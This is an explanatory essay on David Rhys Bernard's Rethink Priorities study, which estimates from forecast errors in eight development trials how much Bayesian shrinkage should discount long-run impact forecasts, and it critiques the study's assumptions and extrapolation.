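# Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating: David Rhys Bernard's estimate of how far to trust long-run impact forecasts

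## Why a Bayesian gives less weight to estimates of distant effects

*Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* is a 2023 study by the economist David Rhys Bernard for Rethink Priorities, a think tank that researches where money and effort do the most good. It examines how far to trust estimates of what an action will achieve decades, centuries or millennia from now. Donors who want to do the most good often have to choose between a smaller benefit that is fairly certain and a larger one that is distant and hard to predict. If a charity gives cash to poor households, a researcher can say with some confidence how much more they consume and save a year later. To estimate the effect in year fifty, the researcher has to guess whether the cash set off lasting growth in income, what became of the children, and how the wider economy adjusted, so that estimate deserves less trust. Bernard used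 forecasts of the results of eight development trials to estimate how much less. On the preferred estimate, a predicted effect 561 years ahead should be counted at a tenth of its stated size.

The study is part of the CURVE sequence ("Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation"), a series by Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigations Team. The team wanted to consider alternatives to expected value maximization, the rule that one should add up the value of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, and pick the action with the highest total. It also wanted to test a conclusion that many people draw from the rule, that reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential) should come before everything else. Bernard's report is the seventh of the nine that follow the introduction. In that introduction, Bob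 Fischer and Hayley Clatterbuck place it at the end of the part on existential risk, where the reader has accepted the rule for the sake of argument. Bernard's result therefore doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. The decision-maker in the model maximizes expected value throughout, and gives less weight to distant estimates when working out what the expected value is.

### From an estimate to a belief

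Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, supplied the starting point in its *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was answering donors who estimate a donation's value from a string of rough guesses, admit that the estimate could be far off, and use it anyway, reasoning that it is as likely to be too low as too high. Karnofsky thought this last step was a mistake because they were ignoring how good the evidence was. By that reasoning, someone who could certainly save a drowning child at the cost of a $1,000 suit would walk past if they guessed wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives.

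People can easily mistake an unbiased estimate for one they can use without adjustment. Unbiased means that if you estimated the same action many times, the errors would average out. But a donor has only one estimate, probably a high one (or it would not have attracted attention), and needs to know how good the action is likely to be. Superb actions are rarer than middling ones, so among all the actions with an estimate of 100, more will be middling actions with estimates that are too high than superb actions with estimates that are too low. Their average true value is therefore below 100. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose organisation Giving What We Can was among those Karnofsky had criticised, agreed with this much in the comments and compared it to IQ tests. If someone scores 150 on one test, in a population that averages 100, you should expect a lower score on the next.

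Karnofsky found a correction in use at BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers by user reviews. The site treated every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site-wide average, which was then 3.66 out of 5. A beer with one five-star review scored about 3.78, and a beer with a hundred five-star reviews scored about 4.88. The ten imaginary reviews act as a *prior*, a belief about the beer before anyone has reviewed it, and real reviews gradually outweigh them.

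Charity estimates come with no count of reviews, so Karnofsky used variances instead. Both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and the wider of the two counts for less. In Bernard's terms, the estimate is a *signal*: the true benefit plus an error. The variance of the error is the *forecast noise*. Combining signal and prior gives the *posterior expected value*:

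posterior expected value = w × signal + (1 − w) × prior mean

w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + forecast noise)

The weight w is 1 for a noiseless signal and approaches 0 as the noise grows. Statisticians call the resulting pull toward the prior *shrinkage*. Suppose the signal is 100 and the prior mean is 0. If the noise variance equals the prior variance, w is one half and the posterior expected value is 50. If the noise variance is nine times the prior variance, w is one tenth and the posterior expected value is 10.

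A Bayesian moves the estimate from the signal toward the prior mean, which need not be zero. In an example from Bernard's full post for Rethink Priorities, the signal is 1, the prior mean is 0.5, and the prior and signal have equal variances, so the posterior expected value is 0.75. With a prior mean of zero, it would be 0.5. If the prior mean were higher than the signal, updating would raise the estimate above the signal.

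A reader of Bernard's post credited the general formula to Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. The formula is a textbook result in statistics, but Amodei did write it up for this purpose at Karnofsky's request. Karnofsky reported the same rule as an average of the two means, weighted by their inverse variances. Amodei was wary of applying it. In the comments on GiveWell's post, he explained that he meant the mathematics to show that raw estimates mislead, and that making a precise adjustment is much harder. The adjustment requires a number for the prior, and Karnofsky could not see where that number would come from. The prior for a deworming charity could be the average deworming charity, the average health charity, or the average charity of any kind. Bernard puts numbers on both the prior and the noise, which the people who brought the formula into this debate advised against.

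GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (December 2023) describes how staff still use judgement to adjust the inputs to a calculation one at a time, without a formal prior on the final figure. They count only 13% of the gain in adult income that one long-run trial of childhood deworming found, because nobody has replicated the result and it looks too large given the trial's modest effects on outcomes such as years of schooling. With a prior mean of zero, a weight of 13% would correspond to a noise variance about 6.7 times the prior variance. The staff find it easier to judge what deworming could plausibly do to a wage than how cost-effective a whole programme should be.

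Karnofsky tested how well shrinkage protects against very large claims by applying the formula to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands money and threatens some unimaginably large harm if refused. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the claimed value X has an error with a standard deviation of X, the posterior expected value is X ÷ (X² + 1). This is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.01 for a claim of 100, so larger threats should influence you less.

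That result holds only if the noise grows with the size of the claim. In Bernard's model the noise depends only on how far ahead the forecast reaches, so with a prior mean of zero, a signal a thousand times as large gives a posterior expected value a thousand times as large. Shrinkage of this kind sets what fraction of a distant benefit to count, and a large enough benefit can still outweigh nearer ones. Ord rejected Karnofsky's treatment of the mugger, arguing that the right distribution in such cases is neither normal nor log-normal. This is a serious objection, because under a prior with fatter tails, where enormous values are rare but not extremely rare, a large signal can be discounted much less.

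### Adding the time horizon

Duncan Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, brought time into the formula. The hypothesis in the title is an objection to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should largely decide what we do. According to the objection, distant effects are so hard to predict that they wash out of the decision and leave the near-term effects to settle it. Webb imagined an altruist who receives a separate signal for each future year t:

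s(t) = u(t) + ε(t), where the variance of ε(t) is f(t)

Here u(t) is the true benefit in that year, ε(t) is the error, and f(t) is the forecast noise, which rises with t. The prior for u(t) has a mean of zero and the same variance, σ², in every year. The weight on the signal now depends on the year:

w(t) = σ² ÷ (σ² + f(t))

The posterior expected value for year t is then w(t) × s(t). Suppose the signal is 100 in every year, and the noise variance starts at zero and grows by a tenth of σ² each year. The altruist's posterior expected value is about 91 in year 1, 50 in year 10, 10 in year 90 and 1 in year 990.

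Someone who watched this altruist's choices without knowing the reason for them would conclude that the altruist cares less about later years. Gabaix and Laibson (2022) call this pattern "as-if discounting" in *Myopia and Discounting*, and Webb took the idea from an earlier version of that paper. Gabaix and Laibson wanted to explain why people and animals so often act impatiently. Monkeys that choose between sooner and later rewards in an abstract task on a screen behave as if a reward loses 10% of its value per second. When researchers gave the same monkeys a foraging task with similar timing, the impatience nearly disappeared. A built-in taste for early rewards should have shown up in both tasks. Gabaix and Laibson attribute the difference to animals' poor foresight in tasks they don't understand.

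Pure time preference is different, although it can produce similar choices. In *Discounting for climate change*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves describes the standard way economists value a possible future. They add up the well-being of everyone alive at each time, multiply each total by a weight for how much well-being at that time matters, and sum the results. With a positive rate of pure time preference, that weight is lower for later dates, so a given amount of happiness in the year 2300 counts for less simply because of when it occurs. Webb's altruist keeps the weight at 1 for every date. A benefit that the altruist could foresee perfectly would count in full, however distant, because f(t) would be zero and w(t) would be 1. Two benefits due in the same year can also be treated quite differently if one is easier to predict. Better forecasting raises w(t), but it would not change the mind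 of someone who values later happiness less. Gabaix and Laibson conclude that as-if discounting carries no normative weight. A donor who thinks it wrong to value future people less than present ones can therefore accept Webb's model without contradiction.

The two kinds of discounting also tend to reduce a benefit's weight at different speeds. A constant rate of pure time preference that halves a benefit's value in ten years leaves about 0.2% of it after ninety. In the example above, where the noise grows linearly, the weight also halves in ten years, but a tenth is left after ninety. Forecast noise would produce a constant discount rate only if it grew exponentially, which Gabaix and Laibson regard as a heroic assumption.

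An altruist who follows the formula can still make a bad choice in a particular case. Gabaix and Laibson describe a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Most potholes are small, so the driver's prior for the payoff from hitting one has a mean of −1 and a variance of 1. At that distance, the noise in the driver's estimate has a variance of 9. This pothole is deep, with a true payoff of −4, while swerving now has a payoff of −2. Drivers in this position will on average expect a payoff of −1.3 from hitting the pothole, so they will hold their course and receive −4. They have reasoned correctly from what they knew, and the formula is right on average across the potholes that the prior describes, but it tends to underestimate the harm from the rare deep one. A longtermist could fairly object that a prior drawn from ordinary charitable projects would lead to a similar underestimate if a few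 actions really do have enormous effects on the far future.

### What the model takes for granted

Bernard adopts Webb's set-up, including several assumptions that affect how far the estimates can reach.

- The signals are unbiased. If estimates of some kind run high as a rule, someone has to subtract the excess first, and measuring the excess takes a record of true outcomes. The signal also has to be free of the prior. A GiveWell estimate whose inputs already include sceptical adjustments would shrink twice: a raw figure of 100 that deserved a weight of one half would end up at 25.
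- The errors follow a normal distribution and are independent from year to year. Gabaix and Laibson assume zero correlation to keep the exposition simple. In practice one wrong premise in a long-range model can spoil the figure for every year at once, and then a thousand favourable years are worth little more as evidence than one. The formula also ignores what an early benefit might reveal about a later one. If effects persist, a precise signal for year 1 should help with year 50.
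- The prior is normal too. Bernard doubts that this suits many existential risk cases, and gives the example of someone who expects AI to go either really well or really badly. That belief has two peaks, with little in between.
- The prior has a mean of zero. Bernard defends this for an intervention picked at random, before any research, when harm is as likely as benefit. Once somebody has screened a set of interventions for promise, the prior for that set should be higher.
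- The variance of the prior is the same at every horizon. Only the ratio of noise to prior variance affects the weight, so if the prior widened with the horizon as fast as the noise did, distant signals would lose nothing relative to near ones.

Webb also assumes that f(t) rises with t but doesn't say how fast. That rate determines how quickly the weight falls, and a researcher can measure it, at least over a couple of decades.

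## How forecast error was measured in eight development trials

To find out how quickly forecast noise grows, Bernard needed forecasts over different lengths of time and the actual outcomes. He took both from *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023), which he wrote with two researchers at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. The paper uses randomized controlled trials (RCTs), which assign a treatment by chance so that later differences between the groups measure its effect. The long-run results of these trials were already available. The researchers set those results aside, forecast them from the earlier survey data, and then compared the forecasts with the results.

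### The surrogate index

The forecasts came from a statistical method called the surrogate index, not from human judgement. Athey, Chetty and colleagues developed the method for researchers who can't wait decades for a result. Their paper, *The Surrogate Index*, came out in the *Review of Economic Studies* in September 2025, but Bernard and colleagues worked from a 2019 draft.

Suppose a programme gives cash to randomly chosen parents of eight-year-olds, and a researcher wants to know whether it will help the children finish high school. The children are now ten, so graduation is eight years away. The researcher knows whether each child is enrolled in school, how they score on tests, and how tall they are. The forecast then takes three stages:

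1. Find a separate group of people with records of both their outcomes at ten and their graduation at 18, and fit an equation that predicts graduation from enrolment, test scores and height.
2. Apply the equation to the ten-year-olds in the trial, which gives each of them a predicted chance of graduating.
3. Subtract the average predicted chance in the control group from the average among children whose parents received cash. The difference is the forecast effect.

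As an invented example, suppose that being enrolled at age ten is associated with a 30-point higher chance of graduating, and each extra standard deviation of test scores with a 10-point higher chance. If the cash raised enrolment by 10 percentage points and test scores by 0.2 standard deviations, but did not change height, the forecast effect on graduation is (0.1 × 30) + (0.2 × 10) = 5 percentage points.

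This is right only if the outcomes at ten carry the whole effect of the cash. The *surrogacy assumption* states that, among children with the same early outcomes and the same background, those whose parents received cash are exactly as likely to graduate as those whose parents did not:

P(graduation | early outcomes, background, cash) = P(graduation | early outcomes, background)

The surrogacy assumption fails if the cash also improved the children's social and emotional skills, which nobody measured. It also fails if something unobserved, such as ability, affects both the early outcomes and graduation. Researchers can't test it without long-run data on treated people. Athey and colleagues prove that if the outcome has no upper or lower limit, then without surrogacy the data can't rule out any value of the long-run effect. The method also needs the equation from the separate group to hold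 for the children in the trial, which economists call comparability.

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, which raised participants' average employment rate over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The forecast was 1.1 points using only the first quarter's data and 6.1 points using six quarters. This was a fairly easy test, since the nine-year average includes the early quarters the forecaster has already seen. *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (2026) used data from the same programme and also found that two quarters were too few for surrogacy to hold, while with six or more a test did not strongly reject it.

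Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people, was harder to forecast. In *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, Hung and Chen (2026) used earnings and employment in years two and three to forecast the programme's effect in year four, only one year ahead. The standard surrogate index forecast a gain of $7.05 in weekly earnings, but the trial showed $15.30. For the share of weeks in work, the forecast was a gain of 0.80 percentage points, and the trial showed 2.87. Trainees give up earnings while they study, so low early earnings can reflect either investment in training or poor prospects, and the standard method doesn't distinguish between the two. The estimates are imprecise, but a direct test on the full trial data rejected surrogacy for both outcomes.

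Failures like this are probably common. According to *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026), treatments often affect the outcome through channels that bypass the surrogates. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check how much a forecast depends on the assumption. If researchers can specify how treatment and long-run outcome are related among people with the same surrogates, they still get a single estimate. Otherwise, they get a range. The paper uses a poverty programme in Pakistan to show why such checks matter.

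Bernard wanted to know how far off such forecasts are and whether they get worse the further ahead they look. He did not need surrogacy to hold, because errors caused by broken assumptions are part of the forecast error he wanted to measure.

### From survey waves to forecasts

Bernard's post for Rethink Priorities uses eight of the paper's nine trials, leaving out the one in Bangladesh that tested an empowerment programme and an incentive to delay marriage.

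| Country | Treatment | Length of follow-up (years) | Survey waves after treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | Cash conditional on schooling | 12 | 5 |
| Kenya | School uniforms and HIV education | 7 | 3 |
| Sri Lanka | Cash grants to very small businesses | 5 | 12 |
| Uganda | Cash grants | 9 | 3 |
| India | "Graduation" programme for the very poor | 7 | 3 |
| Pakistan | Psychotherapy for depressed mothers | 7 | 3 |
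| Mexico | Conditional cash transfers | 6 | 7 |
| Kenya | Deworming pills | 20 | 4 |

The outcomes range from income to depression. To put them on one scale, the researchers divided each effect by the outcome's standard deviation in the control group, and flipped the sign where a lower number is better. An effect of 0.1 means the treatment improved the average outcome by a tenth of that standard deviation. Across all nine trials, the long-run effects averaged 0.105.

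Because each trial surveyed people several times, the researchers could forecast the same result from several distances. In a trial with five waves, they forecast the fifth from wave 1 alone, then from waves 1 and 2, and so on up to waves 1 to 4. The horizon is the time between the latest data used in the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of deworming's effect on income after ten years has a horizon of eight years if it uses the first two years of data, and four years if it uses the first six. Forecasts with shorter horizons therefore use both more data and more recent data, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Every horizon of twelve years or more comes from the deworming trial.

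In their main analysis, Bernard and colleagues fitted the prediction equation to each trial's own control group, which almost guarantees comparability. In practice, a forecaster would have to use an equation fitted to some other population. The errors measured in the trials therefore leave out the error that arises in real forecasts when the two populations differ.

The forecasts' own margins of error were not enough to measure the noise in the forecasts, because they don't cover the error from a failure of surrogacy. The standard errors of the surrogate estimates were on average 52% of those for the trials' actual long-run results, because the method discards variation in the outcome that the early data can't predict.

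### Estimating how fast the noise grows

The error in each forecast is the forecast effect minus the effect the trial later measured. Bernard averaged the errors in a meta-analysis, which gives more weight to precise estimates and accounts for the tendency of errors within a trial to be correlated. The mean error was −0.047, with a standard error of 0.027, so the forecasts were on average too low by about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The errors had a standard deviation of 0.133, which is larger than the average effect the researchers were trying to forecast.

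Webb's model requires unbiased signals, so Bernard added 0.047 to every forecast. This lets him use the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome, as a measure of noise:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

The bias contributed only about 0.002 to this sum, and the variance about 0.018. After the bias is removed, the mean squared error is the forecast noise, f(t).

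Comparing squared errors at short and long horizons could still mislead, because some questions are harder than others. If people attempt long-range forecasts only when a question looks easy, long-range forecasting will seem more accurate than it is. Bernard therefore used *question fixed effects*, which restrict the comparison to forecasts of the same result. The estimate then depends, for example, on whether the forecast of deworming's ten-year effect on income gets worse when the data stop at year two instead of year six, not on whether income is harder to predict than height.

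With fixed effects, the squared error grew by 0.0009 a year (95% confidence interval −0.0013 to 0.0031), which is Bernard's preferred figure. Without them, it grew by 0.0026 a year (95% confidence interval −0.0006 to 0.0058). Neither estimate differs significantly from zero, but the data are also compatible with noise that grows more than three times as fast as Bernard's preferred figure.

Fixed effects lowered the slope, though they should have raised it if the long-range questions had been easier. The long-range questions in these trials may have been harder. Another possible reason is that Bernard made the line pass through zero at horizon zero, which can produce a slope even when the noise isn't growing. For example, if the noise were 0.018 at every horizon and the typical horizon were seven years, the line would have a slope of about 0.0026. Fixed effects normally give each question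 its own starting level, so the fixed-effects slope of 0.0009 is the better measure of growth.

Bernard set the variance of the prior to 0.054, the variance of the long-run effects that the trials measured, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.23. The weight at horizon t is then 0.054 ÷ (0.054 + 0.0009t). It is 0.86 at ten years and 0.75 at twenty, so a forecast shrinks by at most a quarter across the range of the data.

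### Is the growth small?

Bernard calls the annual increase in mean squared error very small, noting that it would take 231 years to reach 0.2, an effect size psychologists often treat as small. But that benchmark is in standard deviations, while mean squared error is in squared units. A typical error of 0.2 standard deviations corresponds to a mean squared error of 0.04, which the same slope (about 0.00087 per year before rounding) would produce in about 46 years. By then the typical error would be nearly twice the average effect in these trials.

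A footnote in the post for Rethink Priorities mentions the difference in units but contains an arithmetic error. It says the root mean squared error would take 516 years to reach 0.44, the square root of 0.2. The correct figure is 231 years, when the mean squared error reaches 0.2. The figure of 516 appears to come from dividing the square root of 0.2 by the yearly growth in the *squared* error.

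The 46-year estimate also depends on noise starting from zero. Bernard assumes this because nothing is left to forecast at horizon zero, which is sensible in principle, but the trial forecasts were already well off at the horizons he could observe. Over seven years, growth of 0.0009 a year adds only about 0.006 to the noise, a third of the 0.018 in the data. At a horizon of one year, the Job Corps forecast missed more than half of the earnings gain.

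Suppose, as a rough calculation that is not Bernard's, that the noise started at 0.018. The weight would then start at 0.054 ÷ (0.054 + 0.018) = 0.75 instead of 1. This is probably too pessimistic, since 0.018 is an average over all the horizons, but some starting noise seems likely. The weight on very distant effects would change little, because the added noise is equivalent to about twenty extra years of noise growth. Near-term estimates would now need noticeable shrinkage too, so they would lose some of their advantage.

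### Which trials, and which forecasts

Researchers usually return to a trial after many years because it had clear early effects that they expected to last. Such effects are easier to forecast than most, so these trials may understate how quickly forecasts of a typical programme get worse. Some programmes may also be harder to forecast over any length of time. Bernard and colleagues found an average absolute error of 0.059 for simple treatments, such as deworming pills, and 0.107 for complex ones, such as psychotherapy, but with only 16 treatments the difference was not significant.

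The bias may also change with the horizon. For outcomes in the final survey wave of each trial, Bernard and colleagues estimate that the mean error became more negative by 0.008 a year, with a standard error of 0.006 when they compared forecasts of the same result. This could easily be chance, but if the trend were real, ten years would add 0.08 to the bias, more than the entire 0.047 correction that Bernard applies at every horizon. He looked for such a trend in the data for his post and reports that it was small and insignificant.

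A more basic problem is that Webb's model treats each signal as the true effect plus an error unrelated to that effect, whereas these forecasts underestimate large benefits by more than small ones. When Bernard and colleagues plotted the forecasts against the measured long-run effects, the average slope was 0.3, so the forecast for a true effect of 0.3 would be about 0.09. Adding 0.047 to every forecast can't fix this. It would raise the 0.09 to about 0.14, still less than half of the true effect, and would raise a forecast of zero for a useless programme to 0.047.

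The slope of 0.3 probably exaggerates the problem. The measured effects contain sampling error, which flattens the slope even if the forecasts are good. Bernard and colleagues tried to rule this out by plotting the forecast errors against the measured effects, and found a steep downward slope. But each error is the forecast minus the measured effect, so the new slope must equal the old one minus one, about −0.7, whatever the cause. The other estimates also suggest that 0.3 is too low. If forecasts generally missed 70% of the true effect, that alone would give the errors a variance of about 0.026, which is more than Bernard's total of 0.018.

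A sound statistical forecast should also show some pull toward zero. Bernard and colleagues' predictions for individuals vary much less than the actual outcomes, with an average slope of about 0.12, and they count this as a bias. In a correctly fitted linear regression, though, that slope equals the share of the variation it explains, and in their examples the two are close. For hours of skilled work in Uganda, both are 0.09. When early data barely predict who will do well, a good forecast puts everyone near the average.

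The same thing happens to forecasts of treatment effects. As the horizon grows, the early outcomes predict less, so the predictions for the treatment and control groups converge and the forecast effect shrinks toward zero. A donor who then applied the Bayesian weight would shrink it a second time.

This also affects the estimate of growth. A forecast that falls toward zero as the evidence runs out can't miss by much more than the true effect. Donors often rely on estimates that stay at full size, such as a cost-effectiveness model in which a benefit continues undiminished for decades. Those can miss by any amount, and their noise could grow considerably faster than 0.0009 a year.

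## From twenty years of data to thousands of years

Bernard's data stop at a horizon of twenty years, while the decisions he has in mind turn on centuries and millennia. He therefore assumed that the noise keeps growing at the same yearly rate indefinitely, an assumption he calls heroic. If b is the yearly growth, the noise at horizon t is b × t, and the weight on the signal becomes:

w(t) = 0.054 ÷ (0.054 + b × t) = 1 ÷ (1 + t ÷ 62.3)

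The 62.3 is the number of years the noise takes to grow as large as the prior variance. It equals the prior variance, 0.054, divided by the unrounded slope, about 0.000867. The weight at 62 years is therefore one half. It falls to 10% when the noise reaches nine times the prior variance, after 9 × 62.3 = 561 years, and to 1% when the noise reaches 99 times the prior variance, after 6,168 years.

The introduction to the Rethink Priorities post gives 1,600 and 18,000 years for the same two points, which would require a value of about 180 instead of 62.3. The post's summary and results table both give 561 and 6,168 years, which fit the published slope and prior variance. The larger figures probably come from an earlier draft.

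Gabaix and Laibson showed that linear noise leads to hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls as the horizon lengthens. With Bernard's numbers, the rate starts at 1.6% a year and drops to about 0.9% at fifty years and 0.16% at 561 years.

### Six versions of the estimate

Bernard repeated the calculation with steeper slopes, and with noise that speeds up or slows down over time.

| Case | Years until the weight is 10% | Years until it is 1% |
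|---|---|---|
| Preferred slope (0.0009 a year) | 561 | 6,168 |
| Upper end of its 95% interval (0.0031) | 158 | 1,735 |
| Slope without question fixed effects (0.0026) | 187 | 2,047 |
| Upper end of its 95% interval (0.0058) | 84 | 923 |
| Noise that speeds up | 68 | 337 |
| Noise that slows down | 13,276 | 484,318 |

All the alternative slopes are steeper than the preferred one, because Bernard used only the upper ends of the confidence intervals. He left out the lower ends, which are negative, because a squared error can't be negative and long-range forecasts are unlikely to beat short-range ones. That is a good reason to ignore negative slopes, but the interval also contains every slope between zero and 0.0009. Half the preferred slope would put the 10% point at about 1,120 years, and with a slope of zero the weight would never fall. The data are therefore compatible with longer horizons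 than the 561 years Bernard calls a best-case estimate.

The last two rows of the table use the formula f(t) = b × t^β, where the exponent β is 1.5 for noise whose growth speeds up and 2/3 for noise whose growth slows down. Estimating the exponent would take far more data, so Bernard picked both values himself and presents the rows as a robustness check.

He also kept b at its linear value, which accounts for much of the gap between 68 and 13,276 years. With the same b, the three curves meet at one year, because 1 to any power is 1, and they separate well within the range of the data. At twenty years the noise is 0.078 with an exponent of 1.5, 0.017 with a straight line, and 0.006 with an exponent of 2/3, so the curves can't all describe the same trials. The meeting point also depends on the unit of time. If Bernard had counted in decades, the curves would have met at ten years, and the 10%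 points would have been about 147 and 4,200 years.

A fairer comparison would make the curves agree at twenty years, where the data end, and let them separate after that. Bernard did not make this comparison. The noise becomes 0.0173 × (t ÷ 20)^β, and the weight falls to 10% after about 185 years with an exponent of 1.5 and about 2,970 years with an exponent of 2/3. The longer time is then 16 times the shorter one, instead of 195 times.

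### What shape should the noise have?

The econometrician Francis Diebold (2017), writing about an early version of Gabaix and Laibson's paper, noted that everything in their model depends on how the variance of the forecast error behaves. Linear growth in that variance is natural for a random walk, which takes an independent step up or down each year and has no normal level to return to. The variances of the steps add up, so doubling the number of years doubles the variance.

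Some economic data do look like this. *An empirical evaluation of some long-horizon macroeconomic forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2026) used long annual records of ten macroeconomic variables, with up to 18 countries for each. For variables that seem to have no fixed average, a random walk gave reasonably well-calibrated forecasts 10 and 25 years ahead, meaning its stated margins of error were about right. Lunsford and West conclude that good calibration is possible up to 25 years but not 50. Linear growth therefore has some support slightly beyond Bernard's range, though this evidence concerns the path of whole economies rather than the effect of one action.

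Errors about a trend build up faster. If a model gets the yearly growth of a benefit wrong by a fixed amount, the error grows in proportion to time, and the squared error grows in proportion to time squared. An exponent of 2 is therefore quite plausible for estimates that rely on an assumed growth rate.

Noise can also level off. For a quantity with a stable average, there is a horizon beyond which a forecast contains no more information than the average does. *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, a Bank of Canada paper, estimates that horizon for a range of economic variables.

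The trial forecasts should have a similar limit. Always guessing the average long-run effect would give a mean squared error of 0.054, the variance of those effects. Bernard's line passes 0.054 at 62 years and keeps rising. But surrogate index forecasts shrink as the early data become less predictive, so they shouldn't do much worse than the constant guess at any horizon.

This limit doesn't make distant forecasts more useful. A forecast that does no better than a constant guess gives the donor no information, but the formula, which is meant for full-size signals, would still give it a weight of one half.

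Suppose the trial forecasts were already shrunk by exactly the right amount. The correct weight for a full-size signal would then be 1 − (mean squared error / 0.054). At twenty years this is about 0.68, compared with about three quarters in Bernard's formula. If the noise in full-size signals grew linearly through that point, the weight would reach 10% after about 380 years instead of 561. This change is noticeable but smaller than the effect of the exponent.

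### Adding up the years

The far future can matter even if each distant year gets a low weight, because there are so many distant years. A donor has to add up the posterior expected values for all of them. Webb found that if the signal stays the same forever, the total is infinite when the noise grows linearly or more slowly, but finite when it grows faster than linearly, as a power of time.

At very long horizons the noise is much larger than the prior variance, so the weight is close to 0.054 ÷ f(t). With linear noise the weights fall like 1/t, and their sum grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does, whereas with an exponent of 1.5 they fall like 1/t^1.5, which is fast enough for the sum to stay finite.

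An infinite total can still grow extremely slowly. For a signal of 1 unit a year, Bernard's preferred slope gives:

total over T years = 62.3 × ln(1 + T ÷ 62.3)

This comes to about 37 units over 50 years and 1,034 units over a billion years, a ratio of 28 to 1. Without shrinkage, the ratio would be 20 million to 1. Making the future ten times longer adds only about 143 units. A project with a signal of 30 units a year for 50 years, and nothing afterwards, would produce about 1,100 units, slightly more than the 1,034 from a project with a signal of 1 unit a year for a billion years. Without shrinkage, the first project would produce 1,500 units and the second a billion.

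So under linear noise, a constant, very long-lasting benefit still beats an equally large one that ends after fifty years, but it no longer beats every alternative. How far this holds depends on the exponent. The curves in the next table, including one with an exponent of 2, are all set to agree at twenty years. Only the linear case's figure of 561 years is Bernard's.

| Exponent | Years until the weight is 10% | Total over 50 years | Total over a billion years |
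|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2,970 | 37 | 68,000 |
| 1 | 561 | 37 | 1,034 |
| 1.5 | 185 | 35 | 103 |
| 2 | 106 | 34 | 55 |

The totals hardly differ over fifty years but differ by a factor of more than a thousand over a billion years. With an exponent of 2, the first fifty years are worth more than all later years combined. The same is true of Bernard's own curve with an exponent of 1.5, which has much more noise at twenty years. Its total for an endless signal is about 38 units, 21 of which come from the first fifty years.

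A donor who can't decide between the exponents but wants to maximize expected value would average the totals rather than pick a middle exponent. If all four exponents were equally likely, the average would be about 17,000 units, nearly all of it from the exponent of 2/3. Even a 1% chance that noise grows that slowly would add about 680 units. Uncertainty about the noise curve therefore tends to raise the expected value of the far future, even though most of Bernard's alternative cases lower it.

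### If the benefits grow

These totals also assume that the signal is the same size every year. If it grew in proportion to time, perhaps because the population that benefits keeps expanding, its growth would cancel the decline in the weight under linear noise. Every distant year would then add about the same amount, so the total would grow in proportion to the length of the future. A signal that grew by a fixed percentage every year would eventually outgrow all four noise curves.

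The noise would probably grow too. If ten times as many people stand to benefit, an error in the estimated benefit per person also matters ten times as much, so the variance of the noise rises a hundredfold. It makes more sense to widen the prior as well than to hold it fixed, since the same action can do more good or more harm in a larger population. If the prior's standard deviation also rises tenfold, the weight on a distant signal doesn't change and the benefit counts ten times as much. With a fixed prior, the weight would fall to about a hundredth. The signal is ten times larger, so the posterior expected value would fall to about a tenth, and it is hard to believe that an action is worth less because it helps more people.

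*When Decay Meets Stakes*, a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also compares growing stakes with declining forecast reliability, but uses a simpler model in which reliability falls exponentially. If stakes grow by 3% a year and reliability falls by 2% a year, the value of acting on a forecast a century ahead is 2.7 times its value today. If reliability falls by 5% a year, the multiple is 0.14. According to the essay, the actions with the highest stakes may also be the hardest to forecast, in which case multiplying average stakes by average reliability would overestimate the value.

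### How much depends on the prior

Bernard held the prior variance at 0.054 for every horizon to keep the model simple. He writes in his Rethink Priorities post that the variance more likely increases with the horizon, because someone who knows nothing about an action should be even less sure of its long-run effects than of its short-run ones.

If the prior variance stayed in proportion to the noise, the weight would not fall. But in Bernard's set-up the noise starts at zero and the prior variance at 0.054, so if both rose by 0.0009 a year, the weight would fall from 1 toward a limit of one half. Even if the prior variance grew only a tenth as fast as the noise, the weight would never drop below about 9%, and the billion-year total would rise from 1,034 units to about 91 million.

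Vasco Grilo, a regular commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, has argued both that the prior variance grows over time and that it shrinks. In a November 2023 comment on *Rethink's CURVE Sequence* (2023), JKM's review of the series, Grilo wrote that the prior variance intuitively grows as fast as the noise, so the signal would need no discount. Grilo originally took the same view in a comment on Bernard's post, but now argues there that, without any information, one should expect an action to have a much greater effect in 10 years than in 10 million. The prior variance should then decrease, and Grilo suspects that the weight on the signal would fall to 10% in less than a century. With Bernard's noise, that would require the prior variance to halve about every forty years.

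Bernard replied that more work on the prior would be valuable, but he wasn't sure it was a crucial consideration. He added that predicting long-run effects seems to matter more to people who lean toward near-term causes than to those who lean toward longtermism. But the arithmetic suggests that the prior is crucial, at least for totals. If the prior's variance halves every forty years, a constant signal adds up to about 46 units however long it lasts, compared with 91 million over a billion years if the variance grows a tenth as fast as the noise.

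Both of Grilo's intuitions may be partly right, because the typical effect could shrink over time while the variance grew. Most effects probably fade. A charity that builds a school, for example, may only be doing what the government would have done a few years later. But a few rare cases can account for most of the variance. If one action in a thousand has a lasting effect a hundred times the usual size, it contributes about ten times as much to the variance as all the others together.

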